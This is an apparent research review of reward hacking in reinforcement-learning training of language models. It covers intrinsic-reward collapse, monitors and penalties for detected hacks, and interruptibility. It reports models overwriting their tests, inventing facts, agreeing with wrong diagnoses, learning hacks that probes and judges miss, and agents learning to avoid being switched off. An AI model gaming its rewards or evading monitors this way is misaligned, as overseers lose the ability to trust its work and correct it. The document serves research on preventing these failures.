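Language-model trainers use intrinsic reward mainly because correct answers are expensive to collect. Some leave out the task reward and train on a signal from the model itself. Zhao, Kang and colleagues used a measure of confidence called self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). It is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's prediction for each token, averaged over the answer's tokens. The score is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

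Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, with self-certainty in place of the usual reward for correct answers. Agreement with the most common answer in the group was also tried as a reward. The table gives accuracy on two sets of test problems.

| Reward | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% |
| Correct answers | 10 steps | 75.8% | 59.6% |
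| Correct answers | Full run | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| Agreement | Full run | 82.0% | 63.6% |
| Confidence | 10 steps | 81.1% | 61.8% |
| Confidence | Full run | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Both internal signals produced real gains. The confidence-trained model also improved at writing code, whereas the model trained on correct answers did not improve on one of two coding tests. But the confidence-trained model's accuracy was slightly higher after ten steps than at the end. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it agrees with the results of *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which the same model and others were trained on the same problems with nearly the same settings. Under confidence and entropy rewards, accuracy generally rose for up to about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below where it started. Only Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, kept improving.

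Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the early gain to better instruction-following. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to appear when multi-step reasoning changes direction.

Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers has had a similar result. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one. On a set of about 17,400 difficult problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the agreement reward jumped, and the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost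 every question.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a collapsed model still reasoned coherently. At step 846, it correctly worked out that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. Every rollout answered 0, so they all earned full reward.

### Why these signals reinforce what is already common

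*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained on rewards of this kind converges on giving its most common answer every time, provided that answer stays in the lead and each update makes it more probable. A model that answers 12 in 40 percent of its attempts and 15 in 35 percent will move towards always answering 12, even if 15 is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives the same result and concludes that training locks in a wrong leading answer. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward, its most likely answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three of them.

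This kind of reward favours hacking in a model that already hacks in most rollouts. Suppose a trainer withholds the test reward of 1 from hacks but gives 0.3 to rollouts that take the most common approach in their group, and honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time. If most rollouts hack, a hack receives 0.3 and an honest attempt receives 0.2 on average. If most rollouts are honest, a hack receives nothing and an honest attempt receives 0.5 on average. The same rewards would therefore preserve or eliminate hacking depending only on which behaviour was more common when the trainer began withholding the test reward.

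He and colleagues also compared five internal rewards on one small model. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, but the models gamed them in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The self-certainty and agreement rewards took longest to fail. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The timing depended heavily on the model, and one Llama model failed by step 40.

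### What prevented the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several test sets, so a trainer can tell when to stop by checking accuracy on a small number of problems with known answers; one percent of the training set was enough. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also avoided the collapse over three passes through the data.

Small training sets also helped prevent collapse. He and colleagues' models did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but did when trained on 512 or more. One likely reason is that, with few problems, a model soon answers each one consistently, so every rollout in a group earns the same reward and the updates stop. With thousands of problems, inconsistent answers keep appearing, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to eliminate them.

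The evidence conflicts on whether to take the reward signal from a frozen copy of the model. Shafayat and colleagues computed the most common answers once, from the starting model, and trained the model to match them. Training remained stable, and accuracy was similar to that reached when the most common answers were recomputed during training. Zhao and colleagues used the frozen starting model to score confidence. Around step 100, the trained model learned to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when they updated the scoring model along with the trained one.

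The two signals probably differ in what a model can do to earn them. A frozen vote sets one target answer per problem, which the model can no longer change. The model earns the reward only by giving that answer, which is often correct. A frozen confidence score rates any text, so the model can still exploit it by searching for text that scores well.

Other methods combine signals. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), accuracy under plain majority voting fell sharply on all three models tested, while the paper's own method remained stable. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines agreement with confidence and also claims to avoid collapse. The strength of these claims depends on how long the runs were, because the best single-signal settings of He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before failing.

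Making the model check its own work gave a more promising result. He and colleagues trained models on arithmetic puzzles, in which checking whether an expression equals the target is much easier than finding one that does. They used the model's own verdict as the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, which the researchers interpret as attempts to exploit the checker. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the models actually solved rose throughout. The researchers never withheld reward, so the gaming may have receded because solving the puzzles had become the more reliable way to earn it.

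### Taking the internal reward away

A trainer can delete the intrinsic reward or replace it. With a mixed reward, deleting the intrinsic part reduces the problem to ordinary extinction, because the hack then earns nothing and the intended solution earns e_A. If the intrinsic reward was the only reward, the trainer has to replace it, because deleting it would leave the agent nothing to learn from.

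The successful measures above began before the models collapsed, so they are evidence about prevention rather than removal. Removal faces the earlier problem of groups without a useful contrast. If a model answers 0 to almost everything but still gives one correct answer in a thousand, and the trainer starts rewarding correct answers, only about 3 percent of groups of 32 answers will contain a correct one and produce an update.

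Shafayat and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001, so it pulls the model weakly back towards its starting point. If the collapsed model's log-odds differ from the starting model's by 10, the pull is as strong as a reward gap of 0.01.

Recovery should also depend on how much of the old ability is left. The model that worked out 68.4 grams and answered 0 needs to change only its last step, and a short phase of supervised training might be enough. A model that writes random text before its answer has more to relearn. A trainer who has kept a checkpoint from before the collapse can go back to it instead of repairing the collapsed model.

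### Whether a trained model rewards itself

People sometimes explain persistent reward hacking by saying that the model finds it rewarding. The claims above concern a different kind of reward, a number that the training system computes and uses to change the weights. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the model receives no such reward. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, a LessWrong post, makes this point about any agent with a training cut-off, which still chooses actions after deployment but no longer learns from feedback. If a deployed model hacks, it does so because of the weights that training produced, and there is no reward to withhold.

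After training ends, a model may still write that all the tests pass and then continue more confidently, but this is an effect of the text in its context, not of reward. Intrinsic reward can sustain a behaviour only while training continues, as it does in a system that keeps training while in use. For example, Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues both trained models on the test questions themselves, with agreement as the reward.

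Researchers also dispute whether trained models pursue reward at all. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they generally won't. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but the trained system need not value reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. For example, if training rewards an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

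The writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses this exchange in a request for proofs or experiments. The objection is strongest for systems that plan. A game-playing program such as AlphaZero searches ahead for moves with a high predicted outcome, so it pursues its estimate of reward even when its weights are fixed. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy without this kind of planning.

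That restriction still covers much of language-model training, but it doesn't settle what those models learn. The training algorithm is designed to increase reward, but the policy it produces may or may not aim at reward. An update that strengthens whatever worked can also strengthen reasoning about what the grader will accept, if that reasoning leads to high scores. Turner's argument shows that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't rule it out.

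A model that hacks from habit will continue until enough updates have changed it, even if the prompt states that hacks are no longer rewarded. A reward optimizer that believed the statement would stop at once, without any update, and would start again when it believed that hacks were being rewarded again. A trainer could therefore hold the weights fixed, vary only the prompt's description of the reward, and measure the hack rate each time. A sharp change in the rate would be evidence of reward-seeking, unless the model was treating the statement as an instruction not to hack.

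## Penalising or dropping detected hacks

When a trainer can't close a loophole, withholding reward requires a monitor to detect hacks, and the trainer has to choose what to do with the rollouts the monitor flags. Wong and colleagues compared the options across 670 training runs. Their results broadly fit the detection inequality, which gives the share of hacks a monitor must catch to remove the advantage of hacking. They also found that the share a monitor catches can fall as a model trains against it.

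### Three tasks with loopholes

The coding task, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests, is one of three. In the second, the model answers patients' questions from an online medical forum. The researchers added a leading question to each, suggesting a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if it is consistent with a physician's reply. The hack is to agree with a wrong suggestion, which earns 0.5.

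In the third task, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward adds up scores for detail (the number of checkable claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports) and quality. Detail counts double, and the model can exploit this loophole by inventing facts.

In all three tasks, an ideal honest answer earns at least as much reward as the hack, but the model can't always produce one. When detail counted double, a model that had learned to hack wrote biographies that scored 2.42 on average. Biographies from a model trained with equal weights would have scored about 1.8 under the same scoring. A biography full of true details would have scored higher than both, but a model of this size may not have learned enough facts to write one.

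The researchers trained with GRPO, using sixteen rollouts for each of sixteen problems per step. Training lasted 400 steps for the coding and medical tasks and 200 for the biographies, where hacking begins earlier. They ran each condition ten times, with the data in a different order each time. The model answered without writing out any reasoning first. For comparison, they measured the model before training, after training with the loophole closed, and after training with the loophole open and no monitor.

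The researchers used two kinds of realistic monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that reads the answer and scores it for reward hacking. Neither had information about the particular loophole. The coding probe, for example, was trained on other datasets of deceptive and sycophantic answers. They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels.

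### Three sizes of penalty

In the coding task, the penalty for a detected hack was 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0 times the reward for passing the tests. A penalty of 1.0 exactly cancels the hack's gain, so the three sizes correspond to partial withholding, full withholding and punishment. This comparison used the probe.

The probe caught 51 percent of hacks in sample answers collected beforehand and wrongly flagged 9.6 percent of the other answers. At the point where hacking usually began, the model solved about 35 percent of problems honestly. With these figures, the inequality from the section on learning rules, d > (1 − s)/w + f, gives the detection rate required for each penalty.

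| Penalty, as a multiple of the reward for passing | Reward left for a detected hack | Detection rate needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 140% (impossible) | No reduction in hacking |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 75% | Most runs still hacked |
| 2.0 | −2.5 | 42% | Fewer runs hacked, but some gave only wrong answers |

The probe's 51 percent is enough only for the largest penalty, which also worked best. This ranking is weak support for the inequality, because any theory in which larger penalties deter more would predict it. The complete failure of the smallest penalty is more informative, because a detected hack still earned 2.0 under it, four times as much as an honest failure. The researchers found that the model learned to hack despite these light penalties, without first having to evade the monitor.

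Partial penalties worked in *Countdown-Code*, where detection was perfect and the honest success rate could reach about 78 percent. At that success rate, a penalty of 0.5 requires detecting only 44 percent of hacks.

The result for the middle penalty is weak evidence against extinction. If the probe caught about half the hacks, the other half earned full reward, so the model was still rewarded intermittently. The judge came closer to the required detection rate. On the sample answers, it caught 67 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of the other answers, which puts the required rate at 68.5 percent. The model also hacked in most runs with the judge.

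Making the probe more sensitive worked much like raising the penalty. At its strictest setting, the probe caught 13 percent of the sample hacks, and penalties based on it had no effect. At its loosest, it caught 88 percent but also flagged 40 percent of the answers that were not hacks.

Large penalties can also make runs degenerate, as 40 percent did when the penalty had double weight and grew with the monitor's score. Suppose the monitor gives an honest but wrong answer a score of 0.2. The penalty is 0.2 × 6.0 = 1.2, which lowers the answer's reward from 0.5 to −0.7. An empty answer that receives no penalty earns 0, so GRPO reinforces it if nothing in the group solves the problem. In the example that the researchers describe in detail, nearly all the answers the monitor flagged were honest attempts.

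Only 12 of the 670 runs degenerated, and two of those had no clear connection to a monitor. The researchers count a degenerated run as a hacking run, so these failures don't make the largest penalties look more effective than they were.

### A monitor that is right nine times in ten

An example from Wong and colleagues agrees with the inequality. The monitor is right 90 percent of the time, the penalty is 1.0 and the success rate is 35 percent. The inequality then requires a detection rate of 75 percent, which the monitor exceeds, and honest attempts do earn more than hacks (about 1.25 against 0.8, as calculated earlier).

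These are averages over problems of very different difficulty. For a problem that the model solves honestly with probability s, an honest attempt is worth

0.5 + 3.0s − 0.3

where the 0.3 is the cost of false alarms. This equals 0.8 when s is 20 percent. On any harder problem, the hack still pays better, even with nine in ten hacks detected. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20 percent at the start, so many of them must have been below the line.

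This helps to explain a failure in an earlier benchmark by the same three researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), which used the same coding task and penalty size. In one run with a 90 percent accurate monitor, a few hacks got past the monitor around step 50, and by step 100 hacks made up about a fifth of all rollouts. The run ended with a high hack rate although the monitor stayed accurate. The researchers compared the hack's 0.8 with the 0.5 that a plain wrong answer earns, and concluded that training would favour hacking over failing.

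They suggested a penalty of 4.0, which would bring the average value of a hack down to −0.10. An honest attempt that always fails would be worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so hacking would be worth less than an honest attempt even on a problem the model can never solve. They also warned that answers that weren't hacks but were flagged by mistake would lose more reward.

Other results in the benchmark fit the inequality less well. With a monitor that is right only 70 percent of the time, a hack has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt, so hacking should have spread more easily than with the 90 percent monitor. Yet only one penalty run in the benchmark ended with a hack rate above 20 percent, and the reported averages imply that it used the 90 percent monitor. With three runs per condition, this may be chance. The inequality also compares only expected rewards, and a model that rarely tries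 the hack may not learn within 200 steps which behaviour earns more.

### Penalties compared with dropping

When the trainer drops flagged rollouts, the hacks that the monitor missed still earn full reward. For example, the monitor might catch nine of the twelve hacks in a group that also has four honest failures. The table gives the sum of the hacks' advantages for this group, which roughly measures how strongly the update reinforces hacking.

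| Treatment of the nine detected hacks | Sum of the hacks' advantages |
|---|---|
| Dropping | +3.5 |
| Withholding the reward | +1.9 |
| Punishing, with a double penalty | −1.9 |

On a problem like this, where every honest attempt fails, only the punishment pushes against hacking, though withholding still does better than dropping.

The experiments mostly agree with this ordering. In *Steering RL Training*, the hack rate went above 20 percent in four of fifteen runs with dropping and one of fifteen with penalties, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three. Dropping did less damage to the model's coding ability. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with dropping solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties.

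Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every rollout that met their definition of a hack, but four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted a rollout as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Correct answers that also overwrote the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the overwriting. Failed attempts to overwrite the tests stayed in as well. When the model later met a problem it could not solve, it had already learned to overwrite the tests.

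A penalty with the same labels also leaves those correct answers unaffected, but it discourages overwriting on the problems the model fails. In the earlier benchmark, penalties with perfect labels kept hacking near zero, while dropping detected hacks let it rise to 0.9 percent. That is a much milder failure than four runs in ten, but the earlier benchmark had only three runs, each half as long. If the true failure rate were 40 percent, all three runs would avoid failure about 22 percent of the time.

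Dropping detected hacks can also fail when the monitor flags too many rollouts. In one of the earlier runs, the monitor eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts, which left a small batch. Correct answers were rare, so the few missed hacks earned most of the reward in that batch, and hacking became the dominant behaviour within a few steps.

The later paper nevertheless recommends dropping detected hacks rather than penalising them when the detector is a probe. The main reason is that penalties changed the models' internal activity during training, so the probe gave the same text lower scores than it would have given on the original model's activity. Dropping prevented this change completely, but the models still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With judges, dropping had no advantage over penalising.

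The two studies therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Both found that stronger interventions suppress more hacking. The earlier study used a probe trained on examples of the same loophole and a judge whose instructions listed overwriting the tests as a hack. Its three short runs with such well-informed monitors were unlikely to show how penalties affect a weaker monitor over 400 steps. Neither monitor in the later study had this information, so its setup is closer to the situation of a trainer who does not yet know what the model will exploit.

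### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the coding problems, using three sets of 992. Before training, the model could solve 20 percent of the standard set, 38 percent of the medium set and 49 percent of the easy set. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the standard set but in only 60 percent of runs on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and runs with monitors showed the same trend.

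The inequality can't explain the result obtained without a monitor, because an undetected hack always earns full reward, while an honest attempt sometimes fails. Part of the explanation may be how strongly training reinforces the first hacks. A single hack gets an advantage of +1.73 in a group with three correct answers and twelve failures, but only +0.88 in a group with eight correct answers and seven failures. So a rare hack grows about half as fast in the second group, and training reinforces more honest solutions. With a monitor, easier problems also lower the required detection rate. For the coding probe with a penalty of 1.0, that rate is 90 percent when the model solves 20 percent of the problems and 61 percent when it solves 49 percent.

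Some of the difference may come from how the researchers count, since hacks are less likely to outnumber correct answers when the model gets half the problems right. The counting method can't fully explain the later start, and it can't explain the models' slightly better performance on the common test set (about 4 percentage points). To check whether the easy problems had only postponed the hacking, the researchers extended those runs to 800 steps and found almost the same hack rates as at 400.

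Another way to make reward for honest solutions more common is to reward models for each test they pass, instead of only for passing them all. This delayed hacking slightly, though the delay could be due to chance, and barely changed how much the models hacked in the end.

### When the monitor gets worse during training

The main objection to all these methods is that training against an imperfect monitor can favour the hacks it misses, because those keep their reward. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the model has no information about the monitor. The detection rate in the inequality then falls as training continues, and a hack that did not increase expected reward at the start of a run may do so by the end.

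The objection applies to withholding reward as much as to larger penalties, as long as a monitor decides which rewards to cancel. It is weaker when the trainer closes the loophole, because a hack that depends on it then gets no reward, whether or not anyone notices the hack.

There is good evidence that penalising detected hacks can lead to hacks that the detector misses. In the first three runs with a judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 percent on the same runs, so adding a second judge afterwards may not be an independent check. In one setting of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, hacks that the monitor could not detect reached about 26 percent of rollouts when detected hacks were penalised. Wong and colleagues cite Baker and others (2025), who found that penalising hacking in a model's written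 reasoning can leave the hacking in place and make the reasoning less honest.

A monitor can lose accuracy even in a run with no recorded hacks. In one such run, with the probe at a sensitive setting, false alarms gradually disappeared. When the researchers then tested the probe on hacks from other runs, the share it recognised had dropped from 89 to 48 percent. If that model had discovered a hack later, the probe would have missed about half of the instances. The drop is also hard to explain as a side effect of learning to hack, since this model never learned to.

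One response is to use a more robust monitor. The researchers compared four judges and found that the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate on sample answers before training, at 85.7 and 85.2 percent, but models trained against GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for models trained against Qwen3-235B. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do in training. Letting the judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. The researchers say they would need to test more judges to be confident in the pattern.

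The kind of errors a monitor makes also matters, because training cannot exploit errors that follow no pattern. A simulated monitor that is right 70 percent of the time, with random errors, did as well as the judge or better. By the inequality, the judge should have done clearly better, since it had 67 percent detection and few false alarms. The most likely reason is that the simulated monitor's detection rate stayed at 70 percent, while the judge's did not hold steady. No real monitor makes purely random errors, so the simulation gives a target for monitor design but is not something a trainer could use.

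Dropping detected hacks instead of penalising them answers only part of the objection, and only for probes. It kept the probe as accurate as it was at the start, which is useful if the trainer wants to rely on the probe later, but it did nothing about hacks the probe never recognised.

The best results came from a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs of the same task. It suppressed hacking both when the researchers repeated those runs and when they ordered the data differently. The model's internal activity did not shift away from what the probe detected in the repeated runs, but with reordered data it shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. The method also requires earlier runs to collect the hacks, and few trainers could afford to do every large run twice.

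### Improved designs for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced hard problems with easier ones, dropped rollouts instead of penalising them when the monitor was a probe, and used a more capable judge.

In the medical task, the original probe did not reduce hacking. The improved probe cut the hack rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but the model's accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut the hack rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

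The probe succeeded, but it raised many false alarms. On sample answers, the new threshold caught 75 percent of hacks and flagged 48 percent of the other answers. Penalising every flagged answer would have punished a great deal of good advice. Dropping them only removed that advice from training, and the small loss of accuracy suggests that enough remained to learn from.

The biographies gave a more mixed result. The table shows the scores for detail and correctness, each out of 1.

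| Training | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Equal weights (no loophole) | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Detail counted double, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The researchers define hacking as low correctness combined with high detail. The improved judge eliminated it, lowering the hack rate by 86 points. Correctness ended up higher than before training but well below the level the model reached when trained without the loophole.

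The probe's improved design reduced hacking by only 9 points and left the biographies about 90 percent unsupported. The probe had reached a 68 percent detection rate in training on other examples of invented facts, but it caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged in this task. Dropping rollouts and using easier subjects made the result slightly worse. Changing what happens to detected hacks can't do much when the monitor misses most hacks from the beginning.

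Wong and colleagues were more optimistic in the abstract of an earlier version for the ICML conference, where they claimed that the improved designs cut hack rates from 70–100 percent to zero. In the later version, they claim that some of the interventions returned hack rates to their level before training, which better describes the biography results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a version with only the coding and medical tasks, reported that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole. All of this work used one small model and loopholes that the researchers had built and could measure, so the methods may do worse on hacks nobody has anticipated.

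### How far the results apply to removal

These studies mostly test whether hacking can be prevented. *Steering RL Training* reports that before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of its answers to the coding problems. The medical task is a partial exception because the model agreed with some wrong suggestions from the start, but the aim was still to stop the hack rate from growing.

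In the clean run with the sensitive probe, hacking should have earned more reward than honest work. That setting flagged 40 percent of innocent answers in the sample, so with a penalty of 1.0 the inequality would require a detection rate of about 105 percent, which is impossible. But the run recorded no hacks, so training had no examples of hacking to reinforce. A model that already hacked would have produced such examples in every batch.

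The closest thing to a test of removal is the earlier benchmark's run with the 90 percent monitor, in which hacking spread despite a penalty that continued afterwards. Nine in ten hacks still lost their test reward, but this did not reverse the behaviour. Because the withholding was intermittent and the model often could not solve the problems, the run doesn't show what complete withholding would have done. Withholding worked better in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, which started from models that already hacked.

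Dropping detected hacks looks much less suitable for removing reward hacking than for preventing it. Suppose a model hacks in 99 percent of its rollouts and the monitor catches 90 percent of the hacks, with no false alarms. Training then drops about 89 percent of the rollouts, and 91 percent of those that remain are hacks that the monitor missed. These hacks still earn full reward, and almost no honest rollouts are left to compare them with.

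## Interrupting the behaviour

An operator can also stop a hack partway through, before it earns any reward, much as therapists block a repetitive movement. What the system learns depends on how the training algorithm records the interruption, and some ways of recording it leave the hack as likely as before.

### What the learner takes from an interruption

In a two-step hack, suppose the set-up earns nothing and the second step earns a reward of 1. An agent that has learned the hack expects about 1 from continuing after the set-up. If someone stops it at that point, the prediction error is the value the algorithm records for the rest of the episode minus that expected value. The last row of the table is a different case, in which every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent has 20 steps left with no reward at the end.

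| How the algorithm treats the interruption | Expected from continuing | Recorded | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the episode, no reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| End of the episode, penalty of 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Discards the steps | 1 | nothing | none |
| Fills in the agent's own estimate of the rest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| End of the episode, with 20 costly steps left | −20 | 0 | +20 |

The first row is extinction. The agent learns nothing from discarded steps, as with a dropped rollout. The fourth row is truncation, which programmers normally use when a time limit cuts off a task that would otherwise have continued. Here it preserves the hack, because the agent's estimate dates from when the hack was still rewarded, and the agent never gets past the interruption to collect evidence that the estimate is out of date.

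In the last row, the interruption saves the agent 20, so it works as a reward. If hacking makes the operator step in, the agent will learn to hack to be stopped. A large enough reward for finishing reverses this. With 30 at the end, the agent expects 10 from continuing and loses that if it is interrupted.

GRPO keeps no running estimate of value, so for most language models the outcome of an interruption depends on the score the trainer gives the unfinished rollout. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with penalised steps in *Arctic-SWE*, where they trained coding agents on tasks of up to 100 turns. They warn that under a length penalty, a rollout that exits after two turns can score better than an honest failure that used all 100. To prevent this, they give a score of −1 to any rollout in which a response breaks off midway.

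The same thing could happen to interrupted hacks. Suppose the length penalty grows evenly to 0.5 over 100 turns, and a monitor stops every hack at turn 10. A stopped hack then scores −0.05 and a full-length honest failure scores −0.5. In a group of twelve stopped hacks and four such failures, each hack gets an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the hacks even though they received no positive reward.

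Agents may also learn to produce nothing if there is no penalty for it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that the share of agents that never submitted an answer rose over the first twenty steps of a run, because most early submissions scored near zero anyway. The remedy was to score non-submission at −1.5, below any genuine attempt and above any dishonest one. A trainer who interrupts hacks likewise needs to score an interrupted hack below an honest failure.

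### Agents designed to ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), wanted interruptions to have no lasting effect on what an agent learns. They worried that if an agent loses reward when people stop it, it might learn to prevent them from doing so, for example by disabling the off switch. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of these trips it rains, and the operator shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

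Orseau and Armstrong count this as a failure because the designers wanted the boxes brought in. The same learned behaviour would have been a success if going outside had been a reward hack.

In their formal scheme, an interruption does not end the episode. It temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with another policy, π_INT, such as standing still. After a history h, the agent acts according to

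θ_t I(h) · π_INT + (1 − θ_t I(h)) · π

Here I(h) is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1, and θ_t limits how often interruptions take effect at time t. The limit starts below 1 so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some schedule for θ_t makes

V(best policy) − V(π) → 0

Both values are measured from the situations that the interrupted agent reaches, but on the assumption that no more interruptions follow. The agent should behave "as if it would never be interrupted again".

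Q-learning meets this definition because of how it values future reward. It moves its estimate for an action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, γ discounts later reward, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. Once outside, the robot could carry a box (worth 1) or shut down (worth 0). Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values the trip at 1, the better of the two, however often the operator forces a shutdown. The proof requires that the agent continues to try every action in every state.

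Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, updates its estimates using the value of the action actually taken next. If the operator shuts the agent down on half its trips outside, Sarsa estimates the value of a trip at 0.5, and the agent learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa's update use a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

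Safe interruptibility is therefore the wrong property for removing hacks. An operator could prevent all the harm by stopping a safely interruptible agent every time it tried a hack, but the agent would still value the hack at its old reward and would carry it out if the interruptions stopped. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward function was already correct, so this is not a criticism of their work.

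In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the idea roughly as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In the value formula, r then equals Q, so the estimate does not change. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) mentions the blunter option of switching off learning while someone holds the button down, which also preserves what the agent had learned.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include REINFORCE, can easily be made safely interruptible. Their result therefore does not establish how interruption affects a language model trained with GRPO.

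### When the stop itself changes behaviour

Q-learning ignores interruptions only if the software records them as actions imposed on the agent. If the software records that the hack ended the episode with no reward, Q-learning lowers the hack's value, as in ordinary extinction.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, showed how strong this effect can be in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Their agent used an algorithm that, like Q-learning, can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. It started with a policy that imitated an expert, and the reward added during training was always zero, so the policy should have stayed the same. But when the software marked each emergency stop as the end of the episode, the agent learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. The researchers recommend truncation instead,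 so that the stop leaves the agent's picture of the task unchanged.

This is good evidence that early termination can change behaviour without any penalty. It also shows a drawback, since a stop rules out one behaviour without indicating what to do instead. In another of their experiments, a simulated supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

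Late stops lowered the success rate. Under an older method whose only reward is −1 for a stop, the rate was 62 percent with immediate stops and 1 percent with stops 32 steps late. A monitor that recognises a hack long after it began could cause the same problem, because the agent has to work out which of many steps led to the stop.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method also keeps the agent close to its starting policy, and it succeeded 99 percent of the time at both delays. However, they prove that if this constraint is weak, training selects whichever behaviour avoids being stopped with the least change from the starting policy. If the model already hacks, that behaviour could be a version of the hack that the monitor misses.

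### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested interruption together with a penalty. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A classifier trained on these decisions then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours.

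Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The blocked Pong agent also attempted fewer catastrophic actions over time, from about one in 166 observations during the human phase to about one in 100,000 later. The penalty may account for the whole decline, because every blocked action was also penalised.

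The comparison agents began under the same human oversight, then continued training with the penalty but no blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling towards zero in any of the games.

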